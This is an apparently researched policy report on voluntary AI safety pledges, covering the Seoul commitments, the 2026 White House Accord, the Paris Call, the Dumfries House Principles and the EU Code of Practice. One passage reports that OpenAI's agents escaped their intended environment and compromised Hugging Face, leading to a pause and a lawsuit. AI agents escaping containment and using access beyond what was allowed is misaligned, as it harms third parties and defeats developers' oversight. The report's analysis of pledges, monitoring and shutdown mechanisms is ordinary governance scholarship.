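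The alliance's shallow commitments then made it easier to break. In the ten-developer example, each member of a full coalition nets 6.5 units and would gain 2.5 by leaving. If a government imposed a penalty of 1 unit on every signatory, the gain from leaving would rise to 3.5, but members would still be much better off than without a pledge. If the precaution were a tenth as large, each member would net only 0.65, and the same penalty would leave every member worse off than without a pledge.

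Exits also encouraged further exits. When Barclays left, it said that with most global banks gone, the alliance "no longer has the membership to support our transition", according to Argus Media. HSBC's *Statement on the Net Zero Banking Alliance* (2025) mentioned that "many of our global peers" had also left. Companies may prefer blaming their rivals to admitting political pressure, but share prices offer some support for the banks' explanation. Hartanto and colleagues studied 102 listed banks and found that leaving had no average effect on share prices, though US leavers tended to do better. On several exit dates, the shares of the banks still in the alliance fell.

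Ordinary free riding would not cause such a cascade, because in the basic ten-developer example one departure does not make the next more attractive. Membership in the alliance probably became less valuable as the big banks left, because the remaining banks had less influence over industry standards, had less prestige to share, and were more conspicuous to critics. A tipping point can therefore work in reverse, as it did in the alliance, which had no penalty on outsiders to stop the departures.

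### How far the comparison with AI developers holds

An AI pledge that signatories could leave at a week's notice, losing only their place on a list, would have the same weakness. The alliance failed even though it kept seven-eighths of its banks, and an AI pledge could likewise fail with dozens of small signatories still in it if it lost the two or three frontier developers that matter most. Those developers are mostly American, so a hostile US administration could pressure nearly all of them at once, whereas Washington reached many of the banks only through their US business.

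The banks had promised to change how they treated their customers, some of whom were in an industry with powerful political allies. A developer that promises to test its own models doesn't threaten anyone's access to credit, so politicians have less reason to retaliate. That advantage is smaller if the pledge includes an outsider penalty. If cloud companies jointly refused to serve developers outside a pledge, they would be doing roughly what the states accused the financial companies of doing to coal producers, and the excluded developers would have a strong reason to ask for the same kind of protection.

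## The Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments: many signatories, few obligations

In May 2024, 16 AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul hosted by the British and South Korean governments. Four more joined in February 2025. The signatories mainly agreed that each would write its own safety rules, whereas members of the Net-Zero Banking Alliance had at least shared a temperature goal and a timetable. Letting each company write its own rules made the pledge easy to join and left few ways to violate it.

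### What the text asks for

The text, as reprinted in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policies, contains three main promises. Each signatory would:

1. Publish "a safety framework focused on severe risks" by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025.
2. Set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable".
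3. "In the extreme", not develop or deploy a model at all if mitigations could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

Read literally, the third promise is about as demanding as the pause commitment that Anthropic later dropped, but each company sets its own thresholds and judges whether its own model has crossed them. The text does not define a severe risk or an adequate mitigation. Suppose two developers have identical models that give some help to people trying to make a dangerous pathogen. Both keep the pledge if one sets its threshold at help that would let an untrained person succeed and releases the model, while the other sets its threshold at any useful help to a trained biologist and holds the model back.

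Other wording also gives companies discretion. The phrase "as appropriate" occurs four times, including in the passages on assessing risks during training and consulting governments about thresholds. Companies must explain how outsiders take part in their risk assessments, "if at all". They can withhold commercially sensitive information if disclosing it would do harm disproportionate to the public benefit. The pledge covers only models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models", so a company slightly behind the frontier could argue that it has no obligations yet.

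The signatories' approaches also "may evolve", as long as the companies explain the changes publicly. This clause applies to all eight numbered paragraphs of the pledge, including the one that contains the promise to halt. A company could therefore argue that it may drop even that promise if it gives its reasons.

The text provides for no inspections or penalties and has no minimum participation clause. It also gives no one the power to remove a company from the list, a power the banking alliance had. The commitments are in effect a system of pledge and review, and outside groups have had to do most of the reviewing.

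### Who signed and who published

The UK government drew attention to the signatories from China and the United Arab Emirates when it announced the pledge. The original group included one Chinese developer, Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), and two organisations from Abu Dhabi, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute. MLex (2025) reported that two more Chinese companies, MiniMax and 01.AI, joined shortly before the Paris summit, along with Nvidia and the US start-up Magic. Two of China's leading developers, Alibaba and DeepSeek, did not sign.

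The table shows which companies had published a framework around the time of the deadline. It is based on *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an early 2025 list by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities.

| Safety framework | Original signatories | Joined in February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Published | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI | Magic, Nvidia |
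| Related document only | IBM, Samsung | – |
| None | Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI | MiniMax, 01.AI |

Twelve of the 20 signatories had published a safety framework, though xAI's was only a draft. The Midas Project (2025), a group that monitors AI companies' promises, concluded that most of the original 16 signatories had not fulfilled the whole pledge. These included Meta and xAI, even though both had published frameworks.

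The December 2025 update of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) counted the same 12 companies with published frameworks, so the signatories that had missed the deadline still had none. The 12 included none of the three Chinese signatories and only one of the two from Abu Dhabi. Mistral and Z.ai still had no framework in mid-2026, more than a year after the deadline, according to the *AI Safety Index* (2026), a report card from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. Much of the pledge's international breadth therefore came from companies that had not kept its most easily checked promise.

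### How much the frameworks promise

Some of the published frameworks left out commitments described in the Seoul text. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the 12 frameworks, conditions for halting deployment in nine and conditions for halting development in eight. Only six companies, less than a third of the signatories, had all three: Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

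The frameworks also disagree about how much harm is too much. The Future of Life Institute's comparison includes these definitions:

- **OpenAI** counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars.
- **xAI** focuses on events that carry a non-trivial risk of more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism.
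- **Google DeepMind** distinguishes severe harm from significant but less than severe harm, without giving figures for either.

The institute found that xAI had no procedure linking a breach of its thresholds to a decision about releasing a model. Exceeding a threshold might therefore have no consequences, so having the lowest numerical threshold does not make a policy the strictest.

Companies also measure danger against different baselines. A model crosses one of OpenAI's thresholds for biological weapons if it gives a novice meaningful help beyond the tools available in 2021. Under Meta's 2025 framework, the test was instead whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. If a rival had already released an equally dangerous model, a company's new model could still cross OpenAI's threshold but might not cross Meta's.

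#### Later changes

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, tracked revisions by two companies, including xAI, to their safety frameworks. xAI's February 2025 draft committed the company to external testing of its safeguards and to notifying law enforcement immediately in an emergency. The final version, published in August, dropped the testing commitment, said only that xAI "may" notify law enforcement, and removed specific capability thresholds. By then xAI had released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds in tests of cyberattack skills.

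The third version of Google DeepMind's safety framework dropped a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace as an example of how much AI would have to speed up AI research to cause concern. It replaced the names of three oversight councils with the phrase "appropriate governance function". It also let the company consider, when deciding whether to release a model, how much risk the model would add to the risk from competitors' models.

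OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic have also had provisions that depend on what competitors do. These work like a minimum participation clause in reverse, since one careless developer can release the others from their obligations. Stelling and colleagues warn that this could lower standards across the industry, but they also note the counterargument that fixed thresholds would put careful companies at a disadvantage. By July 2026, the Future of Life Institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned earlier promises to pause unilaterally.

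Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for the changes at xAI and Google DeepMind, whereas Anthropic explained at length why it dropped its pause commitment in 2026. The Seoul text lets companies change their approach if they explain why, so Anthropic arguably complied with it better than the other two, even though it made the larger retreat.

Frequent revision also makes promises harder to track. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy since September 2023, five of them from 2026.

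### Scoring companies against their promises

The Seoul pledge built on eight voluntary commitments that seven US companies made to the White House in July 2023. These covered safety testing, information sharing, security for model weights, rewards for reporting flaws, labels for AI-generated content, public reporting, research on social risks and work on society's greatest challenges. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. The Seoul text restated all eight commitments as "current best practices" and added the frameworks, thresholds and promise to halt.

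The White House commitments were narrower in other ways. No Chinese or Gulf company signed them, and at first they applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market, so a company that stayed behind the 2023 frontier would never have had to do anything. For the September signatories, the White House changed the test to models more powerful than the company's own best.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators taken from their text. They searched material the companies had published by the end of 2024 for evidence that each of the 16 companies satisfied each indicator. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 76 per cent, and the whole team settled the rest.

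The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent and Apple last with 13 per cent, though Apple had signed less than six months before the cut-off. The average for protecting model weights was 17 per cent, and eleven companies scored zero. These low scores may partly reflect secrecy, because the companies had promised to protect their weights but not to publish how they did so.

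High scores are just as hard to interpret. Every company reported what its models could do, but a company has to do that to sell them. Labelling AI-generated images and audio had the highest average score, 92 per cent, partly because half of the companies made no models that generate either. Only OpenAI and Anthropic met the indicator for sharing non-public information with the government, which would be harder to explain as ordinary marketing.

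The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 per cent, while those that signed in September averaged 45 per cent. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments already suited the first group's business practices better. The research on bank pledges also raised the possibility that early signatories are often those that already intend to act.

At the November 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England, four leading developers made a more specific promise to let governments test their models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cited a Politico report that three of the four had not yet given Britain's AI Safety Institute that access by late April 2024.

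#### Grading the Seoul frameworks

Stelling and colleagues, who worked at the non-profit SaferAI, scored the 12 published frameworks from 0 to 100 per cent on each of 65 weighted criteria, which they drew from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A company received less credit for saying it "may" do something than for saying it "will". The median framework scored 18 per cent overall. Anthropic's scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere's lowest, at 8 per cent.

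The scores measure how close companies come to an ambitious ideal, so a score of 18 per cent does not mean that a company broke 82 per cent of its promises. The scores also cover only what companies wrote. G42 came third with 24 per cent, ahead of Google DeepMind and Meta, but SaferAI had helped to write G42's framework. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies that are not at the frontier may find strong promises easier to publish because they face less pressure to implement them.

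The Future of Life Institute uses broader criteria. Seven experts grade companies on 37 indicators, including test results, research and recorded harms. In July 2026 the highest overall grade was Anthropic's C+. Of the eight companies that also appeared in the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), only Meta had improved. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had barely changed, while xAI's score had fallen from 1.17 to 0.65 on a scale that runs to 4.3. The newer edition added indicators for safety incidents and military use, so the scores are not strictly comparable. The index also gives companies credit for answering the institute's survey.

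### Did the pledge change anything?

These scores do not measure the pledge's depth, because they do not show what companies would have done without signing. Anthropic published its first framework eight months before the Seoul summit, OpenAI in December 2023, and Google DeepMind a few days before the summit. The pledge cannot have caused those frameworks, though it may have given the companies a reason to keep them.

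The pledge more plausibly prompted some of the other frameworks. Several companies, including Meta, Amazon and xAI, published theirs in the days around the Paris deadline, which suggests that the deadline at least affected their timing. They may also have been copying rivals or preparing for laws they expected to require something similar.

A rough comparison of signatories with non-signatories gives no sign that signing alone changed much. Among the Chinese developers, Z.ai, MiniMax and 01.AI signed while Alibaba and DeepSeek did not, and none of the five had published a framework by the end of 2025. In the July 2026 index, Z.ai and Alibaba both received a D- for their safety frameworks, and Mistral, a signatory, received an F, as did DeepSeek. The comparison is inconclusive because it covers so few companies, and they operate under different governments.

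Companies that had not signed also had little reason to join. The pledge gave signatories good publicity but no exclusive benefit, and a company that signed and did nothing was still listed as a signatory.

### Starting shallow and deepening later

Supporters of such pledges can reply that a weak agreement is a first step. The Montreal Protocol, for example, became much stricter after countries had joined. A company that would refuse strict rules may accept vague ones, and its rivals can then press it to do more. As with the consensus treaties that economists have studied, broad participation may be worth somewhat weaker obligations.

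The case against a common threshold is stronger because researchers are still working out how to measure many of the dangers, and one chosen in 2024 might have been badly wrong. Wang and colleagues note that voluntary measures let companies try different approaches and align their practices across countries with different laws. Published frameworks can also be compared, so if one company commits to outside audits, others can less easily claim that audits are impractical. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a framework combining the best existing provision on every criterion would score 54 per cent, three times the median.

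The commitments have deepened in some ways. Google DeepMind's framework now covers manipulation, misaligned models and models used only inside the company, and Meta's 2026 framework added the risk of losing control of AI. These additions widened the list of dangers that companies examine, but the promises to stop became weaker.

According to Freshfields' *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, 27 countries and the European Union also set out in Seoul to develop shared risk thresholds before the Paris summit. This was a more ambitious step, but two years later the leading developers still used their own thresholds.

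The Montreal Protocol became stricter partly because two-thirds of its members could tighten the limits for all, and countries that left faced trade bans. Under the Seoul pledge, no majority can bind a reluctant company, and each signatory can loosen its own framework at any time. Public pressure can therefore strengthen the commitments, but competitive pressure can weaken them just as easily.

The strongest evidence for starting with few obligations is that lawmakers have since adopted the idea of a safety framework. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish one and comply with it, whether or not they signed in Seoul, and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation. This gives the frameworks some of the force the pledge lacked. But unless the law also specifies what a framework must contain, it could discourage companies from making precise commitments, since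 writing "we will" carries more legal risk than writing "we may".

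## The slowdown appeal and voluntary accords of 2026

The Seoul pledge left each developer to judge its own models. In July 2026, more than a thousand people who worked for leading developers asked for a reliable way to slow the whole industry, which no single company could provide. Later that year, many of their employers joined one or more of three new initiatives: the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, and the Dumfries House Principles. All three are voluntary and carry no penalties.

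### The employees' statement

"Pacing the Frontier" appeared on July 28. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that its signers included senior executives. Notebookcheck named Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, among them in *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down*.

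According to the newsletter The AI Daily Brief, the signers asked Washington only to back international work on tools, both technical and institutional, that would make it possible to pace frontier AI on purpose. Their reason, quoted by Reece (2026), was that society "may need the option to buy time" to address new risks, develop security measures and strengthen oversight.

The statement did not call for an immediate slowdown. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thought this was one reason so many people signed. An employee could sign without believing it was time to slow down and without endorsing a particular view of the dangers. The statement also used the word "pacing" instead of older terms such as "pause" and "shutdown". Like a consensus treaty, it attracted more signatories by asking less of them. It bound no company, since people signed as individuals.

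Even so, the tools it asked for would address a real obstacle, since developers can see little of their rivals' safeguards. If outsiders could verify a slowdown, conditional promises such as Anthropic's would be worth more. Verification would do less to persuade a company that hoped to gain from a race.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described a growing view among AI leaders that progress might soon require a slowdown, but that no lab could risk slowing down alone. The day after the statement appeared, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he had discussed the "need" to slow AI.

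### From tools to a slowdown

By September, some leaders were asking for more than tools. In a blog post, "An Alien Mind", Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Sloan (2026), in *Pacing consensus*, also quotes Pachocki's hope that voluntary slowdowns would "become commonplace until shared safety bars are established". Pachocki wanted governments to make international coordination a top priority, but until they did, his plan would rely on the kind of voluntary restraint that economists expect to be scarce.

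That summer, OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development after its agents escaped their intended environment and compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). But in early September it released GPT-6 Astra, which it presented as a major step towards AGI. The pause shows that a developer will sometimes slow down alone, at least after an accident that threatens its own business and reputation. It is weaker evidence that a developer would do so to reduce a risk everyone shares.

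#### Amodei's change of emphasis

In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei had predicted that the commercial race would only intensify. "I believe the only solution is legislation", he wrote in a passage quoted by Lockwood. He also doubted that a slowdown would work internationally. He argued that authoritarian countries would carry on even if companies in democratic countries held back, and he saw no way to persuade those countries to stop without a means of enforcement.

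Another essay, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compared political institutions to Treebeard, the slow-moving tree in *The Lord of the Rings*. He wrote that in four years AI models had gone from struggling with single lines of code to producing most of the software at the leading AI companies. If that comparison is right, companies that wait for legislation may act too late.

In September Amodei published another essay, calling for the industry to pace frontier AI development. The essay recommended that the US government waive antitrust restrictions so that developers could work together on safety, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were reportedly already holding discussions.

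A waiver would remove an obstacle to an agreement without giving anyone a new reason to join. Companies that wanted to slow down together could do so with less legal risk, but a company that preferred to race could still refuse. A waiver of US law would also give Chinese developers no reason to slow down. The international tools requested in July could help with verification only if China and the United States were willing to use them. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported that President Trump was unwilling at the time, even after progress at a summit with President Xi.

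#### The commercial objection

In his Council on Foreign Relations article, Connor Martin distinguished between whether the leading companies should slow down and whether they will. Martin previously negotiated binding agreements with companies as deputy director of the US committee that reviews foreign investments for security risks.

Pacing, on his account, means moving money, staff and computing power from the abilities that customers pay for to evaluation and to training that makes a model's actions more compliant and its reasoning more transparent. A company has a business reason to do this only if extra spending on safety earns at least as much as extra spending on capability. Martin cites a leaked filing in which Anthropic reported a 2025 operating loss of $8 billion, while its revenue had grown more than tenfold to $4.6 billion. Slowing down would mean giving up a lot of growth that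 a company with such large losses needs.

The argument is persuasive about ordinary commercial incentives but gives little weight to a company's interest in its own survival, the motive that can sustain pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Leaders who publicly say they cannot safely continue at full speed may believe the risk is high enough for this motive to sustain pacing.

### What the companies signed

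The table compares the three texts. The Paris Call stayed open to new signatories after its launch, so its column gives the first published list.

| | White House Accord | Paris Call | Dumfries House Principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date (2026) | September 29 | November 9 | December 4 |
| Companies | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Cohere, Hugging Face, Synthesia, Black Forest Labs, Sakana AI, Domyn | Contributors from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and others |
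| Public sponsors | President Trump | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Netherlands, Norway | King Charles III, as convenor |
| Main duties | Internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee | Disclosure of risks, the ability to shut models down, compliance with recognised standards | Broad values, including human accountability and prudence at the frontier |
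| Who checks | Each company's own team, chosen auditor and directors | National authorities and independent evaluators | Nobody with formal powers |
| Penalty | None | None | None |

#### The White House Accord

The idea for the Accord came from Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, rather than from Amodei or Pachocki. *Zuckerberg drafted Trump's AI accord, but Microsoft and Amazon didn't sign* (Stan, 2026) summarises press reports that it grew out of a conversation with House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner for Xi the week before. Zuckerberg sent a draft to other executives before they met Trump for lunch on September 29. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gathered support, and he and some administration officials helped shape the text.

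The one-page document is also called the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes its four "layers of controls and audits":

1. A company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, particularly for cyber, biological and chemical dangers. It also ensures that they don't hack into systems in unintended ways.
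2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that any problems are fixed.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors.

The third layer is less demanding than it may sound, because the auditor assesses whether the company's controls "are operating as intended", and the company decides what it intends. For example, if a developer sets up a filter to stop half of all attempts to get help with a cyberattack, and it does, the filter is operating as intended, even if the remaining half would make the model too dangerous to release. The company also picks the auditor, and the auditor reports to the company's directors.

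The wording weakens all four layers. The signatories "believe" that each company "should" implement them. Martin argues that government lawyers would strike both words from a binding agreement because nobody can prove that a company has broken such a promise. The word "will" appears only near the end, where the companies say they "will meet regularly to establish standards and best practices". Martin thought Trump's signature could signal that federal antitrust enforcers would tolerate those meetings, though he considered this unclear.

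Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and praised the industry's "self-policing". Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no enforcement mechanism. Trump said that the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA could deal with harmful uses of AI. Duball noted that Trump left out the Federal Trade Commission, which can act against companies for deceiving the public.

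The Accord could still have some depth for some companies. xAI's safety framework of August 2025 dropped an earlier promise of external testing, so xAI would have to do more than that framework required if it followed the third layer. The eight commitments that companies made to the White House in 2023 also included nothing like the board committee. But Martin found the Accord less detailed than the 2023 commitments, and companies met only about half of the indicators that Wang and colleagues drew from those commitments.

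Nvidia's signature also matters because developers depend on its chips. A chip maker could impose a severe outsider penalty by withholding chips, but the four layers concern a company's own models and don't commit Nvidia to doing so.

#### The Paris Call

French President Emmanuel Macron hosted the meeting that produced the Paris Call. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part, but the United States did not sign. Neither did China, Google or Meta, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*.

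The list of supporters changed within a day. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) listed six countries and ten companies on November 9. The next day, the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) added Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but no longer included the company Sakana AI. The Dutch copy and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) also list verification among the areas that urgently need results, while the Canadian copy does not.

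Unlike the Accord, the Paris Call uses the word "commit" for some of the developers' own duties. They commit to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to have "fail-safe mechanisms" for shutting down the models they control, including during training and internal use. This is the closest that either document comes to the brake that employees requested in July. The text does not say when a developer must use these mechanisms, so a company could install one, never use it whatever its tests showed, and still keep its promise.

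In the most demanding sentence, signatories promise "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards established or recognized by competent national authorities", under those authorities' oversight and with independent evaluation. This adds most in countries where authorities recognise a standard but have not made it compulsory. Where developers must already pass an outside test before releasing a model, signatories have promised to obey the law, and where there is no standard, they have nothing to comply with.

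Other duties are softer. Developers support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with "existing practices". They merely "acknowledge" the danger that users will remove models' safeguards, and "recognize" the importance of internal risk management. Governments, companies and researchers see value in sharing information about serious incidents, but they agreed only to explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help".

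Two provisions could make companies easier to compare and monitor. The signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format, which would help because OpenAI and Meta have measured danger against different baselines. Governments promised employees and others confidential ways to raise concerns about systemic risks without retaliation. Their reports could expose a secret lead or a skipped test before rivals discovered it. But the Paris Call sets no common limits on risk, so two companies with identical results could still disagree about whether to release a model. Stanciuc reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the declaration lacked teeth.

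#### The Dumfries House Principles

King Charles III invited AI leaders to Dumfries House in Scotland in September. The Ditchley Foundation, a British organisation that hosts policy discussions, then ran confidential talks that produced ten principles. *King Charles's AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI* (Constantin, 2026) lists Google DeepMind, Nvidia and OpenAI among the companies that helped draft them.

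The Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) describes the principles' themes: AI should serve people and the environment, developers should be prudent at the frontier, humans should remain accountable, and society should share the benefits and burdens fairly. The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026) adds that humans should remain responsible for the most consequential decisions. These themes are so general that a company could accept them without changing its plans for training or releasing models.

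The foundation said that the principles were not meant to prescribe a regulatory system, and it referred to companies' participation rather than binding signatures. Thesis9's *Are the King's 'Machina Carta' AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026) points out that critics could later quote the principles back at the companies. This is likely the only pressure the principles will create, and it depends on how much the companies care about their reputations. George Osborne, who runs OpenAI's work with governments, welcomed the principles and said that developers had a responsibility "to ensure that safety sets the pace of progress". Sir John Lazar, president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, said that engineers now had to put the principles into practice, with clear accountability at each stage of a system's life.

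### Breadth without depth

The Accord fits the economists' prediction fairly well within the United States. Five of the leading American model developers joined, and it required little of them. Zuckerberg described it as "a start and an accord that the whole industry could come to", which suggests that he chose its terms partly to attract broad support. The Accord is less broad when all frontier developers are counted, because no Chinese company signed.

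The Paris Call is somewhat more demanding and attracted only two of those five American developers, Anthropic and OpenAI. The Dumfries principles are the least demanding and involved companies that had stayed out of one or both of the other agreements. This looks like the familiar trade-off between breadth of participation and depth of commitment.

Individual companies' choices fit the theory less well. In the ten-developer example, a pledge that requires no precaution leaves a company with the same payoff whether it signs or not, so nothing prevents all ten from joining. Yet Microsoft and Amazon did not sign the Accord, even though Satya Nadella and Jeff Bezos attended the lunch. They can hardly have been avoiding a burden, because the text imposed almost none. Six weeks later Microsoft signed the more demanding Paris Call, while Google and Meta, which had accepted the Accord, did not. The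 companies must have considered something besides the burden of safeguards.

#### Politics and sponsors

The Accord may be weak partly because its drafters had about a week to write it after the Hugging Face incident and public calls for a slowdown. They could hardly have negotiated detailed rules in that time, but haste does not explain why they wrote "should" instead of "will".

The sponsors' aims explain more. On the day of the Accord, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The US government could have offered signatories inducements such as faster permits or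 an advantage in federal contracts, but the Accord contained none. Macron's declaration, by contrast, gave national authorities a role. From the start, the Dumfries organisers ruled out writing regulations.

The sponsors may also have influenced who joined. A company may want to please a particular government, or avoid offending it, for reasons that have little to do with how much safety costs. Three texts and three sponsors are too few to separate the effect of the terms from the effect of the politics.

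#### A first step towards law

Supporters can also defend the Accord as a first step. Its text leaves room for later legislation, and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that Washington was considering giving it legal force. Lawmakers can adopt terms from a voluntary text, as California did when it later made the Seoul frameworks compulsory for large developers.

Politics made this less likely at the federal level. Duball reported that Trump continued to oppose legislation and that Congress was at an impasse. Speaker Johnson said that technological change had made an earlier House report on AI obsolete and that consensus was "elusive". A voluntary agreement can also reduce the pressure for a law by letting politicians cite it as evidence that the problem is being addressed. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a commentary for the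 libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomed the Accord as a path towards self-regulation but saw unanswered questions. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center took the opposite view, telling NPR that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race itself would reduce the harm.

Courts may act before Congress does. OpenAI faces a class-action lawsuit over the Hugging Face incident, brought under computer-misuse law rather than a safety pledge. The claimants argue that the autonomy of OpenAI's agents does not excuse the company. If judges came to treat outside audits and board oversight as ordinary care, a developer that neglected them would face greater legal risk. That could give the Accord's four layers practical force, but it would not give companies a reason to sign, because courts could expect the same care from developers that had not signed.

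## The EU Code of Practice: a voluntary code backed by law

A law that binds every developer gives them a reason to sign a pledge only if signing makes the law easier to follow. The European Union has tried pairing such a law with a code meant to help developers comply. Its AI Act imposes duties on every company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published on July 10, 2025, sets out one way to meet those duties. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must still meet the same duties and satisfy the regulator by other means.

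This makes it much easier to get developers to join. In the ten-developer example, staying out is attractive because it saves the 3.5-unit cost of the precaution. If the law makes outsiders take the precaution too, they save nothing by refusing to sign. If proving compliance costs a developer 0.3 units through the Code and 0.5 units another way, it gains 0.2 units by signing, however many others have signed. A small inducement is then enough, as long as developers expect the regulator to enforce the law.

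### The duties and the three chapters

The Act requires all developers, which it calls providers, to document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Developers whose models pose "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models, must also assess and reduce that risk. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, or basic calculations.

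The duties have applied to new models since August 2, 2025. Providers of models already on the market by then have until August 2, 2027 to comply. The duties apply wherever the provider is based, as the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains.

The Code has three chapters:

- **Transparency:** signatories fill in a standard form describing each model, for regulators and for companies that build products on it.
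- **Copyright:** signatories agree not to get round paywalls when they collect training data, to respect websites' machine-readable requests not to be copied, and to handle complaints from rights holders.
- **Safety and security:** this chapter concerns only the most advanced models. Signatories write a safety framework, decide in advance how much risk they will accept, and hold a model back if it exceeds that level.

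The safety chapter resembles the Seoul commitments, and each company still sets its own limits on acceptable risk. But it is more specific about what a company must do. Every signatory must examine four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. By the time it releases a model, it must send a report on that model to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. It must also have outside evaluators test the model, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company can't find a qualified evaluator. It must report serious incidents by deadlines that range from two to 15 days.

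### What signatories get

The inducements come partly from the Act and partly from Commission documents:

1. **Simpler proof of compliance.** A signatory can rely on the Code to show that it meets its duties. The guidelines of the European Commission (2025) add that a company that opts out of a chapter loses this benefit for the duties the chapter covers.
2. **Lighter demands for information.** The Commission focuses on whether signatories are following the Code. It warns that other companies may receive more requests for information and for access to their models.
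3. **Patience in the first year.** The European Commission said that if signatories did not implement everything immediately, the AI Office would treat them as acting in good faith and would not reproach them for violating the Act.
4. **Smaller fines.** The Commission takes commitments made under a code into account when it sets a fine.

The first benefit is limited because following the Code does not create a legal presumption that a company has complied with the law. Only the EU's harmonised technical standards will do that, and the Code is a substitute until they are ready.

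The third was worth little, because the Commission had no power to penalise anyone under these rules until August 2, 2026. The Commission's promise also varied between documents. Its *General FAQ* says only that the AI Office will "not necessarily" consider slow signatories to have broken their commitments. The guidelines offered help to every provider that expected difficulties, whether or not it had signed.

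The size of the fourth benefit is unknown, because neither the law nor the guidelines specify how large a discount a signatory can expect. The law, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 101*, caps fines for signatories and outsiders alike at 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. Below a turnover of €500 million, the €15 million figure applies, so a start-up with a turnover of €50 million could in theory be fined 30 per cent of it.

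A fifth benefit, which has received less attention, is the signatories' taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, which discusses how to apply the Code consistently. It gives signatories some influence over what the rules mean in practice, the kind of members-only benefit that economists recommend. The Commission also shares proposed updates with signatories and invites them to sign again.

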